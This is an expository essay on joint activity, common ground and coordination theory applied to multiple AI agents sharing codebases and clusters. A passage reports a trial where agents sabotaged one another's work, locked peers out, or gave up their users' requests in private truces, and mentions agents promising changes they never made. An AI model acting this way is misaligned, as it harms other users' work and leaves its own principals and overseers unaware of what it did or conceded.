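# Common ground and mutual predictability among AI agents acting jointly

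## What does it take to act jointly?

Joint activity is work that several parties intend to do together, where each party's actions depend on what the others do. Researchers developed the idea from the study of conversation, then applied it to flight crews, relay teams, road traffic and people working alongside automated machines. It is now relevant to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that choose and carry out actions over many steps. Developers run several agents at once on one codebase, network or machine, so an action that would be right for an agent working alone can be wrong because of something another agent did seconds earlier.

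*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records such a case on a running cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that keeps an application's many small services going. A faulty update had left three services on a wrong image, the packaged copy of a program from which a service starts. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had the unrelated job of preparing a trial copy, or canary, of one of those services to take a small share of real traffic at the next release. A listed the services and found three to repair. At 4.5 seconds B read which image the service was using, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the wrong image and was due to receive user traffic at the next release.

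If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up on the good image. B would have copied a service that A had already repaired, or A would have found four faulty services instead of three. Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done no better, because every step was correct when the agent took it. B needed to know that A was about to change the value B had just read, and A needed to know that B was making its list of faulty services out of date.

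In the synthetic experiments of *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026), an agent wrote code against an interface that a partner had meanwhile changed. A message of only about 130 tokens (perhaps a hundred words) describing the change cut the mean number of resulting faults from 2.50 to 0.04. However, the experimenters wrote that message themselves, knowing exactly which change mattered. Agents at work have to find out what a partner needs to know, and they need a reason to pass it on.

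### Joint work and parallel work

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets two criteria for joint activity. The parties must intend to work together, and their work must be interdependent. The paper contrasts this with work done in parallel. If two researchers each write half of a paper and only combine the halves at the end, neither has had to adjust to the other.

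By this test, the two agents on the cluster were not engaged in joint activity. Their work was interdependent, but neither intended to work with the other or knew the other existed. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for this situation. Two coding agents serve two different developers, whose requests happen to touch the same code. In the harder half of the tasks, the obvious solutions clash, but a solution that satisfies both developers exists. A single agent (Claude Opus 4.8) given both requests found one 62% of the time. Two agents working at once, each unaware of the other, succeeded 16% of the time. They succeeded 26% of the time when told that a peer existed, a gain the researchers could not distinguish from chance, and 20% when given a message channel.

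Success reached 56% when each agent also received the other's request word for word, with an instruction to communicate and solve both problems together. That condition supplies both information and a shared intention, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that agents can be aware of a partner and still be far from acting jointly with it.

Work can also turn from parallel to interdependent partway through. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler. Each agent claimed a task by writing a lock file in a shared folder. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini made the work parallel again with a new test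 harness that compiled most of the kernel with an existing compiler and a random remainder with the agents' compiler, so that the agents met different bugs in different files.

Agents don't need to act jointly when work divides cleanly like that, but it is easy to see such a division where none exists. On the Kubernetes cluster, A changed only existing services and B only created a new one. Their changes never overlapped, but their work was still interdependent because of what each had read. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a similar failure in a coding project, where one agent wrote a file-permissions function and another wrote its tests. They worked in separate files but had not fully agreed on the interface, so the function returned an integer while the tests expected a string such as "755".

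### The Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues call the parties' agreement to support coordination, which is usually tacit, the Basic Compact. Each party accepts some alignment of goals, which typically means relaxing a short-term goal of its own for the sake of a longer-term one. Each also agrees to be reasonably predictable, acknowledge signals, repair misunderstandings, and tell the others before dropping out. The parties have to keep renewing the compact, and its strength varies. Some teams choose simpler plans because they know theirs is weak.

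Their main example is a convoy of two cars, taken from Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991). Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home. Bob could just follow her car, but he will lose her if she runs a red light or darts through traffic, so she should know he is behind her. Once she has agreed to lead, she drives more slowly, checks her mirror, and avoids the complicated shortcut she would otherwise take.

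Suppose a friend arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it. He sees her turn down one side street after another, concludes that she is lost, and leaves. Alice circles back to look for him. Or Bob takes a wrong turn, and Alice assumes he knows his way from here. Each inference is reasonable given what the driver knows, but the two still get separated. Klein and colleagues conclude that a compact is hard to arrange through someone else, and that a party who intends to leave must say so.

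*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) had earlier derived this duty to signal withdrawal from a formal definition. The paper starts with two drivers who each intend to do their part as long as the other does, and who both know this. These individual intentions are not enough for joint action. A driver who privately discovers that the goal is met, or has become impossible, will rationally drop it, and nothing obliges that driver to tell the other. Each can also suspect that the other has made such a discovery, even when neither has.

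They fix this by weakening what partners may assume about each other. Under a joint commitment to a goal, each member is always in one of three states: still wanting the goal, believing it achieved and wanting this to be mutually believed, or believing it impossible and wanting that to be mutually believed. (Mutual belief means that both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on.) The commitment ends only when the partners mutually believe that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it has lapsed. A member who privately learns that the goal is impossible therefore acquires a new commitment to make this known. Similarly, Bob may not drive off merely because he suspects Alice has stopped leading. The theory assumes that the partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is optimistic for drivers and more so for software agents that may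 never read a message.

The kind of breach described in the convoy example has already occurred among AI agents. *AECP* (2026), which proposes a communication protocol for coding agents, summarises the failures found with CooperBench, a benchmark for pairs of such agents. In one kind of failure, an agent promises changes but never makes them, while its partner goes on assuming they are in place. Whatever the cause, the partner is in the same position as Alice when she keeps leading a car that is no longer behind her.

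Cohen and Levesque hold that ordinary traffic involves no teamwork, since the drivers merely obey the same rules. Klein and colleagues find a Basic Compact even there, because strangers with no common destination still count on one another to follow the rules and signal their turns. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the usual expectations don't apply. Agents that serve different users on one codebase are more like drivers in traffic than drivers in a convoy. On Cohen and Levesque's view, these agents are not a team and owe each other nothing beyond following the rules. Klein and colleagues' view seems more useful here, because it lets one ask agents for signalling and repair even when their only common goal is to avoid wrecking each other's work.

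### Four requirements and ten challenges

In a shorter article from late 2004, Klein and his co-authors, joined by Robert Hoffman, listed four requirements for joint activity. One is the Basic Compact. Another is mutual predictability (the longer chapter calls it interpredictability), which means that each party can forecast the others' relevant actions well enough to plan its own. A third is directability, one party's ability to change what another is doing as conditions change. The fourth is common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and that each believes the others share.

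Directability appeared earlier in work on automation. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) paired it with observability, meaning that people should be able to see what the machine is doing and redirect it. That requirement was one-sided, whereas the 2004 requirement is mutual.

The article derives ten challenges for designers from these requirements. It is mostly about working with human partners, so the last column of the table applies each challenge to an AI agent working with other AI agents.

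| Challenge | What the article asks of a machine | What it asks of an AI agent among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Accept the joint goals and its own role; signal when it cannot continue | Report a failed or abandoned subtask before stopping |
| 2. Adequate models | Model the others' intentions and progress | Track who has which task, and who is stuck |
| 3. Predictability | Act neither capriciously nor unobservably; anticipate others | Keep to announced interfaces; expect a copy of itself to make the same choice |
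| 4. Directability | Let people adjust the bounds on its autonomy during the work | Change course when an agent with the authority to ask does so |
| 5. Revealing status and intentions | Make its state and next actions obvious | Post claims and planned changes where partners will look |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Read signs such as pauses and pace | Read messages, lock files and recent edits before acting |
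| 7. Goal negotiation | Convey and revise goals when the situation changes | Settle clashing assignments without giving away what its user wants |
| 8. Collaborative planning | Treat every plan as tentative | Reopen a plan when a partner's change undercuts it |
| 9. Attention management | Point others to what matters without flooding them | Send the change that affects the partner, in time to be of use |
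| 10. Cost control | Keep the effort of coordination down | Limit the tokens and waiting time that go into messages and checks |

### When every partner is an AI agent

Klein and colleagues were cautious about their own programme, writing that no automation, existing or on the horizon, could enter fully into the compacts people make with each other. At best, they imagined, machines might join a team as a young child does, taking things literally and anticipating poorly. One of their examples is a traveller who wants the least confusing route home. A web service of 2004 could offer the fastest or the shortest route, but it had no information about which landmarks the traveller would recognise.

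The computer scientist William Clancey went further and objected to calling such systems collaborators at all. In his view, true collaboration requires a personal project of one's own, and a machine has only a task. Klein and colleagues were sympathetic but kept the vocabulary because it helps designers see what will go wrong. That defence still holds, because designers can check whether an agent announces that it has dropped a task without first settling whether it has projects. The verdict on language holds up less well, since a present-day model can ask the traveller about landmarks.

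Several challenges carry over to agent-only teams with little change. One is revealing intentions. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system in which agents leave structured comments in shared code to show its purpose to the next agent that opens the file. Interpreting such signals, managing attention and limiting the effort spent on coordination are also much the same whether the partner is a human or an agent.

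Predictability changes more with AI agents. The 2004 paper raised the concern that people cannot predict a machine by asking what they themselves would do. Copies of one model can predict each other this way, but it doesn't always help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a trial in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. Each could have foreseen the others' choice, but they needed to choose different names. The original concern presumably applies again between agents built on different models.

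The compact is harder to maintain when the parties keep changing. Skilled human teams become predictable to each other through long experience, and Klein and colleagues observe that bureaucracies with high turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the lack of it. Agent teams resemble an extreme case of this. Each of Carlini's agents began in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier sessions and relied on progress files to learn the state of the work. *Relic* (2026) makes the related point that if agents A and B agree to rerun the tests before merging their code, and C then replaces B, nothing binds C to the agreement. A tacit understanding wouldn't survive the replacement, so the agreement has to be kept somewhere outside the agents.

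Goal negotiation changes the most, because an AI agent's goals usually belong to someone else. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Agents of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, which is directability without a compact. With one model, Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents agreed on a performance contest, and the losers gave way, abandoning what their own users had asked for. The Basic Compact requires people to relax their own goals, but an agent that does this is conceding on behalf of a user who may not know that a negotiation took place.

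Agent-only teams also lack the human help that work from the early 2000s took for granted. Christoffersen and Woods argued that many human-machine systems perform adequately only because the people in them are resourceful enough to make up for uncommunicative machines, and Klein and colleagues expected human partners to keep supplying the nuance that software lacked. An agent-only team has nobody in that role unless its designers provide someone. In many of the runs where Anthropic's agents did make peace, they asked for a human to step in.

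## What is common ground, and how much of it is enough?

Common ground lets people coordinate in few words. Klein and colleagues give the example of a senior anaesthetist who returned to an operating room partway through a case, saw the monitors and remarked that the patient was "nice and tachycardic" (had a fast heartbeat). The resident answered that this was better than "nice and bradycardic" (a slow one). The patient's heart rate had dropped, the resident had treated it, and the treatment had briefly overshot. The senior anaesthetist understood all of this from the reply, without the explanation a stranger would have needed, and the two could start working out why the heart had slowed.

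Psychologists who study conversation hold that people need enough common ground for their current purpose, but computer scientists showed in the 1980s that no finite amount is enough for some joint actions.

### The three parts of common ground

Klein and colleagues, following the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, divide common ground into what the parties bring with them, the public events so far, and the current state of the activity.

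The parties bring such things as general knowledge, the conventions of the task, and whatever they already know about each other. Clark (1996) explains in the chapter *Common Ground* that people infer much of this from the communities they belong to. If he and a woman called Ann find out they are both classical music enthusiasts, they can treat whatever any enthusiast knows as common ground. If she is also an ophthalmologist and he is not, he can assume she knows about eye diseases, but he knows few of the particulars himself. Two copies of one AI model are rather like the two enthusiasts because they share a great deal of knowledge about programming languages and usual practice, though neither may know the other's assignment. An agent paired with a different model is more of an outsider and has fewer clues about what its partner knows than Clark had with Ann. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive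 Science observes that chatbots have no professions or home towns from which a partner could infer what they know.

Public events so far are the history of the joint work. They include precedents, such as who tends to take the lead, and the loss of options. A surgeon, for example, cannot put back tissue that a colleague has cut out. For two coding agents, the messages that both have read are public events. A change that one agent saves to the shared code becomes a public event only when the other has loaded it. An agent that joins late needs a briefing on these events, as a person would.

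The current state is what the parties see in front of them. It also records what they have done, as the pieces on a chessboard do. For agents, it consists of the files, the running services and the latest test results. Klein and colleagues warn that people looking at the same scene can wrongly believe they all see the same thing. Agents may also check the state at different times. On the Kubernetes cluster, agent B read a service's image 3.7 seconds before agent A replaced it.

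### Grounding

Grounding is the process by which the parties add to their common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, analyse a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On their account, he had managed to ask his question only once her answer showed that she understood it. A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood.

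Evidence of understanding may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn, or continued attention. How much of it people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. A nod is enough in small talk. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker gives a book's identification number and the listener repeats it back before saying thanks. People drawing up a contract check each other's understanding even more thoroughly.

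If every acknowledgement needed an acknowledgement of its own, no conversation would end. Clark and Brennan point out that a relevant next turn avoids this, because it shows understanding and moves the conversation on at the same time. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it, because perfecting it in advance would take longer.

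AI agents that communicate in text have less evidence than people talking face to face that a partner has understood them. They can't see whether a partner is paying attention, and a model can reply "understood" whether or not it has understood the message. The partner's next piece of work is better evidence, provided that it depends on what the message said.

Maintaining a team's common ground takes more than grounding single messages, and Klein and colleagues list six activities that help. Team members prepare together so that they start with the same content and routines. During the work, they offer clarifications and reminders, sometimes just to give a teammate the chance to challenge an assumption. They update anyone who was away or busy when something changed. They monitor one another for signs that common ground is breaking down, watch for anomalies that suggest it has been lost, and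 repair the loss when they find it. For instance, a relay runner waiting for the baton watches the incoming runner's form and may start more slowly if that runner looks tired.

The short message that let the coding agents in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* succeed was an update in this sense. Monitoring is harder to arrange among agents because one agent usually sees only another's messages and changes to shared files.

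### The joint action ladder

Clark breaks the acceptance of a message into four steps, which he calls the joint action ladder. The recipient must attend to the message, perceive its contents, understand it, and act on it. Klein and colleagues illustrate the steps with an email between two co-authors. A virus may have disabled the recipient's mail system, so he never learns that the message arrived. He may skim it in a rush and never read the details, or he may read it and misunderstand. If he does understand it, he still has to act on it, which includes telling the sender how far he got.

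Evidence about a higher step is also evidence about the steps below it. If the recipient replies that he is free all afternoon tomorrow, he must have noticed and read the email, and he probably understood it. Inferring in the other direction is risky, because a message that was sent may not have been read, and someone who read it may still have misunderstood it.

Suppose one coding agent tells another that a function will now return file permissions as a string. The message may wait in a queue until the partner next checks for messages, or the partner may load it along with a hundred others and overlook it. The partner may also expect a string like "rwxr-xr-x" when the sender meant "755", or understand the message correctly but fail to change its code. The sender can rule out all of these problems if the partner's next test compares the function's result with "755".

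Even this downward inference is weaker between copies of one model than between people. A copy might have written "755" without reading the message, because the model tends to write that anyway. An action is good evidence of understanding only if the partner would probably have acted differently without the message.

Mistaken upward inferences lead to what Klein and colleagues call the fundamental common ground breakdown, in which one party wrongly assumes that another knows something and takes the other's failure to ask as confirmation.

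### Common knowledge

If agent B replies that it has understood the change, agent A learns that B knows about it. But B now has the same problem A had, because it does not know whether its reply arrived, and so does not know whether A knows that B understood. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) quotes the psychologist Kyle Thomas on the general difficulty: "How does one read the mind of a mind reader?"

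Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define the levels involved. Let φ be some fact, and let Eφ mean that everyone in the group knows φ. Then E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, E³φ adds another "everyone knows that", and so on. Common knowledge of φ, written Cφ, is the whole endless series:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and …

Distributed knowledge is at the other end of their scale. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if combining what the members know would reveal it, even though no member knows it alone. The two agents on the Kubernetes cluster had distributed knowledge that the canary was faulty. A knew that the image was wrong and B knew that the canary used that image, but neither knew both facts.

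A puzzle about muddy children shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. If their father keeps asking whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, they will always answer "no". But if he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, they will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Alice reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said "yes" at once. She could not reason this way before the announcement because, for all she knew, Bob saw no mud and didn't know that anyone was muddy. The announcement let her know that Bob knew at least one of them was muddy. A group of k muddy children needs k levels of "everyone knows".

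### The coordinated attack problem

In the muddy children puzzle, some finite number of levels is always enough, but no finite number is enough in the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is. They will win if they attack together, but either one will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have no plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured.

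General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it did, and knows that A won't attack without it, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but whoever sent the last message is always unsure whether it arrived.

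Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages will do:

1. If no message arrives, B knows nothing of the plan, so zero messages are not enough.
2. Suppose that k messages are not enough, but that some procedure succeeds with k + 1.
3. Whoever sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The procedure must never let one general attack alone, so the other general has to attack even if the last message fails to arrive.
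5. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages would have been enough. This contradicts step 2.

It follows that generals who insist on a guarantee never attack, even on a night when every message gets through. Halpern and Moses also prove a more general theorem. Where any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. (If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but no message brought that about.)

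Two AI agents would face the generals' problem if one had to switch a server to a new data format at the same instant as the other switched the client, and either switch alone would break the service.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that the generals' difficulty can persist even if they are willing to act on probabilities instead of demanding certainty. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, works through a version with convenient numbers. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to hold or to go. A fair coin toss determines whether conditions are bad or good. The table gives a player's payoff.

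| Conditions | You hold | You go, partner holds | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Good | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Only Row learns how the coin fell. If conditions are good, Row's computer sends a message to Column's computer, and the two computers then automatically reply to each other. Each message has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, so the exchange soon stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent, and chooses.

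Suppose first that Column's computer has sent nothing. Either conditions are bad, which had a probability of 1/2, or they are good and the first message failed, which had a probability of 1/20. Given that nothing arrived, these probabilities become 10/11 and 1/11. Row will certainly hold if conditions are bad. Even if Column were sure that Row would go in good conditions, Column's expected payoff from going would be at most (10/11 × −2) + (1/11 × 1) = −19/11. So Column holds, for a payoff of 0.

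Now suppose Row's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Row knows that conditions are good. Either the message failed (probability 0.1) or it arrived and the reply failed (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), so given that no reply came, the chances are 10/19 and 9/19. In the first case Column's computer has sent nothing, and Row has just worked out that Column will hold in that case. Going is therefore worth at most (10/19 × −2) + (9/19 × 1) = −11/19, so Row holds too.

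The same reasoning applies to Column after one message, then to Row after two, and so on. At every stage, the player's last message is slightly more likely to have failed than the reply to it. If it is common knowledge that both players are rational, they will therefore hold after any number of messages, even though each has known since the first delivery that conditions are good. Rubinstein found this highly counterintuitive. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing and to more than two players, so it does not depend on the artificial alternation of messages.

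### Ways round the result

*A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* explains that the generals cannot coordinate because they need common knowledge to do so and cannot get it from their messenger. One solution is therefore to get common knowledge from something other than messages, and another is to settle for coordination that requires less than common knowledge.

Clark and Marshall (1981) described two sources of common knowledge that need no exchange of confirmations. One is membership of a community. All licensed drivers know what a red light means, and know that the others know. The other is copresence, or being together when something happens. The father's announcement worked because the children heard it together. It would not have helped them if he had told each child the same thing in private.

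Clark builds his definition on this idea. A fact is common ground for a group if some shared basis, such as a scene or an agreement, meets three conditions. Everyone has information that the basis holds, the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has this information, and the basis indicates the fact itself. Clark prefers this definition to the endless series because, he argues, the series would require infinite mental capacity. Even four levels of the series come to 30 separate propositions for two people and over 11,000 for ten.

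Everyone's belief also has to rest on the same basis. Clark imagines that he and his son both believe they have agreed he will be home at six. Clark believes it because of a note he left, which his son never read, and his son believes it because of a different note, which Clark never got. Their beliefs match, but neither is justified. Two agents could end up in the same position if each leaves messages in files the other never opens.

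Shared storage can come close to copresence for agents. Halpern and Moses note that if processors base their knowledge on one common memory, the levels of group knowledge become equivalent, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge. AI agents rarely meet that condition, because each works from its own copy of what it has read, which can go out of date.

**Common p-belief.** The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) replaced knowledge with belief that meets a minimum probability, p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. There are still endlessly many conditions, but a single unreliable message can satisfy them all.

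The electronic mail game without its automatic replies shows how. Row's computer sends one message if conditions are good, and the message arrives nine times in ten. Row is then 90% sure that it arrived. If Column receives it, Column is certain that conditions are good and that Row is 90% sure it arrived. Row and Column then have common 0.9-belief that conditions are good. If Row plans to go after sending and Column plans to go after receiving, Row can expect (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −2) = 0.7, which is better than holding, although Row will go alone one time in ten.

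The confirmations ruined this plan. If Row expects an automatic reply and none comes, the message more likely than not failed to arrive. Whether one unconfirmed message is enough depends on the penalty for acting alone. With a penalty of 2, going is the better choice if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to go. With a penalty of 20, the threshold rises to about 95%, and a message that arrives nine times in ten is no longer enough.

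**Agreement within a time bound.** Everyone must gain common knowledge at the same instant, which is a problem even when every message arrives. If delivery times vary slightly, the sender can't tell exactly when the recipient learned the message's content. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems never strictly attain common knowledge. They propose weaker states for actions that the parties take within a fixed time of each other, or just eventually. The time-bound state would be enough for the agents switching data formats if the server accepted both formats for a minute and messages always arrived within that time. It doesn't help if a message can be lost, because the generals' argument about the last message still applies.

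Halpern and Moses add that parties can safely treat a fact as common knowledge when strictly it isn't, as long as they never encounter anything that contradicts the assumption.

### Does coordination need common knowledge?

Lederman draws a different lesson from the two puzzles. He finds it bizarre that generals who have exchanged seventeen messages still will not attack. People behave more sensibly. In several experiments on close variants of these games, many participants took the risky action after only a few messages.

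Lederman argues that the fault lies in a hidden assumption that the players have common knowledge of one another's rationality, as well as being rational. Generals who have never met might each suspect that the other is a fanatic who will attack regardless, or suspect the other of suspecting this. Even a small doubt like this is enough to stop the induction. In Lederman's version of the mail game, Column thinks it 60% likely that Row is a type who, after one message, goes even though it isn't worthwhile. When Column's computer has sent one message, going is then worth 7/19 to Column, so a perfectly rational Column goes. Other rational players can then go too, because they expect players like Column to go.

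Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that people may never have common knowledge of anything. Suppose two contestants on a game show can see each other and a sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. They win $1,000 each if they both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm. Obviously they should press. But people's eyes differ a little, so for all the first contestant knows, the mast looks 3% shorter to the second. And for all the first knows, the second thinks it may look another 3% shorter to the first. After 37 such steps the height has shrunk to about 97 cm, so the contestants do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

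Lederman argues that they can coordinate anyway because each has plenty of experience of what people do in such situations. People work out how to use unfamiliar doorknobs in much the same way, from their experience with other doorknobs. He suggests that even for conversation, it might be enough that everyone knows something and everyone knows that everyone knows it.

One of the two main replies from defenders of common knowledge is to deny the premise about perception, and so to deny that each step down the mast is legitimate. This dispute matters less for software agents, because two programs that load the same text file receive exactly the same characters, although they may read it at different times and interpret it differently.

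The other reply is that the theorem is about guarantees. *Common Knowledge Revisited* presents the coordinated attack as a case where common knowledge is necessary, and this is true for a procedure that must never let one general attack alone. Lederman's generals have no such procedure, since his model includes a possible situation in which one of them does attack alone. The two positions are therefore compatible, and which one matters to a designer depends on the task. Agents dividing up test failures can act on a good guess about each other, since a wrong guess leads to some duplicated work. But if one agent acting alone would destroy data, the agents should not rely on messages to make them act at the same instant.

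If Lederman's diagnosis is right, people escape the paradox partly because they don't fully trust one another to be rational, or don't reason that far. Copies of one model, built to reason carefully and aware that they are copies, might come closer to meeting the assumption under which the generals stay put, and so might find it harder to coordinate.

### Common ground in recorded work

A separate objection is that Clark's model is hard to apply to real work. In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) tried to apply it to part of a recorded abdominal operation and ran into difficulties. They concluded that common ground is "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism" and advised other researchers to describe joint activity without it.

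They had been less critical in an earlier study of surgery, Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues' *Dissecting Common Ground* (2001), which found Clark and Marshall's vocabulary useful but raised questions about the model. Paul Feltovich, a co-author of that study, later wrote the 2004 chapter with Klein. Koschmann (2016) renewed the objection in *The Trouble with Common Ground*, a commentary on a study of two people programming together. He argued that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges for each person, step by step, during an interaction. Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg defend Clark in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*. They respond to the complaint that his notion focuses too much on what is in people's heads and too little on their situation, and argue that most such criticisms are misplaced.

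The objection is strongest against the view of common ground as a store of agreed facts that grows with each accepted message. Klein and colleagues had already moved away from that view, describing common ground as a process of "communicating, testing, updating, tailoring, and repairing mutual understandings". They hold that it can never be perfect. In the incidents they studied, it was always eroding because people had access to different data and interpreted the same events differently. Teams coped by noticing and repairing the discrepancies, without trying to write down every assumption or copy one another's minds. The parties do not have to think alike. Differences in training or role take extra effort to reconcile, but reconciling them can improve the result.

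This version is easier to study in AI agents than in surgeons. A researcher can use logs to see exactly which messages and files each agent had loaded when it acted, and so where two agents' information diverged. It is much harder to tell from a log how each agent understood a message, which is the part Koschmann found missing from Clark's account.

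## What must each agent model about the others?

An agent's partner model is its representation of another agent's state, intentions, abilities and beliefs. An agent cannot represent everything about a partner, and most of that information would be useless, so the agent must find the few facts on which the joint work depends.

Klein and colleagues reviewed several kinds of team and listed what members most need to know about each other: their roles, the routines the team can carry out, their skills, their goals (including how committed they are to the team's success), and their "stance", such as how tired or rushed they are. AI agents don't get tired, but they run short of time, money, and space in their context windows.

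### A database and its servers

Consider an online shop whose website runs on ten servers that share one database. One AI agent, the migrator, is copying customers' addresses from an old column of the database to a new one, and will then delete the old column. Another agent, the scaler, starts servers when traffic rises and stops them when it falls. The old version of the website's program reads the old column and the new version reads the new column, so both work while both columns exist. Once the migrator deletes the old column, any server still running the old version will fail.

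The migrator may need four kinds of information about the scaler. The first is its state: how many servers it is running, on which version, and whether it is busy with a surge in traffic. The second is its intentions and commitments, such as a plan to add five servers before the evening or a promise to launch only the new version from now on. The third is its abilities, such as whether it can replace all ten servers within 15 minutes. The fourth is its beliefs, including its beliefs about the migrator. Here, an agent believes something if the information it acts on represents that thing as true. Klein and colleagues' list covers the first three kinds but has no separate entry for beliefs, although their whole account of common ground depends on them.

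Other agents' beliefs are easy to overlook. Suppose that at three o'clock all ten servers are on the new version, so deleting the old column looks safe. But the scaler also keeps a few machines with the old version ready for emergencies, because they start faster, and it thinks the old column will stay until midnight. If traffic jumps at five past three, the scaler may launch those machines, and they will fail if the column is gone. A scaler that knew about the deletion would launch the new version instead. The servers, the traffic and the scaler's goals are the same in both cases, so the migrator has to decide whether to delete the column now or wait based on what it thinks the scaler believes.

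### Commitments in place of predictions

An agent has less need to predict a partner that makes commitments and keeps them. Joint intention theory, from which Levesque and colleagues and later Cohen and Levesque derived the duty to signal withdrawal, defines this kind of commitment, starting with a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal p, for a reason q, if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

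This definition can't be extended to a pair just by replacing belief with mutual belief throughout, because the result fails as soon as one partner learns something privately. For example, the migrator might discover a billing program that still reads the old column and that nobody can change. It then has to give up the goal of deleting the column, so the pair no longer share that goal. But the definition required them to keep sharing it until they mutually believed it impossible, and the scaler doesn't know about the billing program. By that definition, they never had a joint goal.

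The final definition therefore asks less of each partner. Two agents have a joint persistent goal p, for a reason q, if:

1. they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
2. they mutually believe that both of them want p;
3. until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

A weak goal is the looser attitude from the convoy example. A partner with a weak goal either still wants p or has to tell the other that p is achieved or impossible. The migrator therefore has to tell the scaler about the billing program. A reading note on *Teamwork* from MIT OpenCourseWare says partners must also communicate when a goal becomes irrelevant, so the migrator has to report it if the shop decides to replace the whole database next week.

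If the migrator stopped without telling the scaler, the scaler would go on avoiding its fast emergency machines for no reason. If the scaler found out from a log, the migrator wouldn't know that it had, and might keep planning around a promise that the scaler no longer considered binding.

Levesque and colleagues observe that one partner will often lose track of what the other is doing. A joint commitment lets it keep working anyway, because the other must tell it if the work becomes pointless. A migrator that can rely on the scaler to launch only the new version doesn't have to forecast traffic or know that the emergency machines exist. The reason q can also include an expiry time. A commitment that expires at six o'clock releases both agents without another message, as long as their clocks agree.

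Mutual belief is still hard to establish among agents that communicate by unreliable messages. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) argues that joint behaviour does not always need it. In the paper's example, General Y finds an enemy camp that she cannot defeat alone. She lays traps to block its retreat, leaves a soldier to explain them to General Z, who is due the next day, and moves on. She then receives a false report that Z has been captured. Z arrives, attacks, and drives the enemy into the traps. The generals never had a common belief about what they were doing, because Z knew nothing of the enemy until he arrived, and by then Y believed he had been captured.

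They did have action-stamped common belief. Each believed, when acting, that the other would do their part, that the other would believe the same when *they* acted, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern show that this is, in a sense, both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour, although parties who must act at the same instant still need ordinary common belief. This suits AI agents, which often work in turns. The migrator could finish copying, leave instructions for the scaler and shut down before the scaler begins to replace the servers. The migrator's beliefs about the scaler need to hold only when it acts on them, so an error it picks up afterwards does no harm.

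### Plans with gaps

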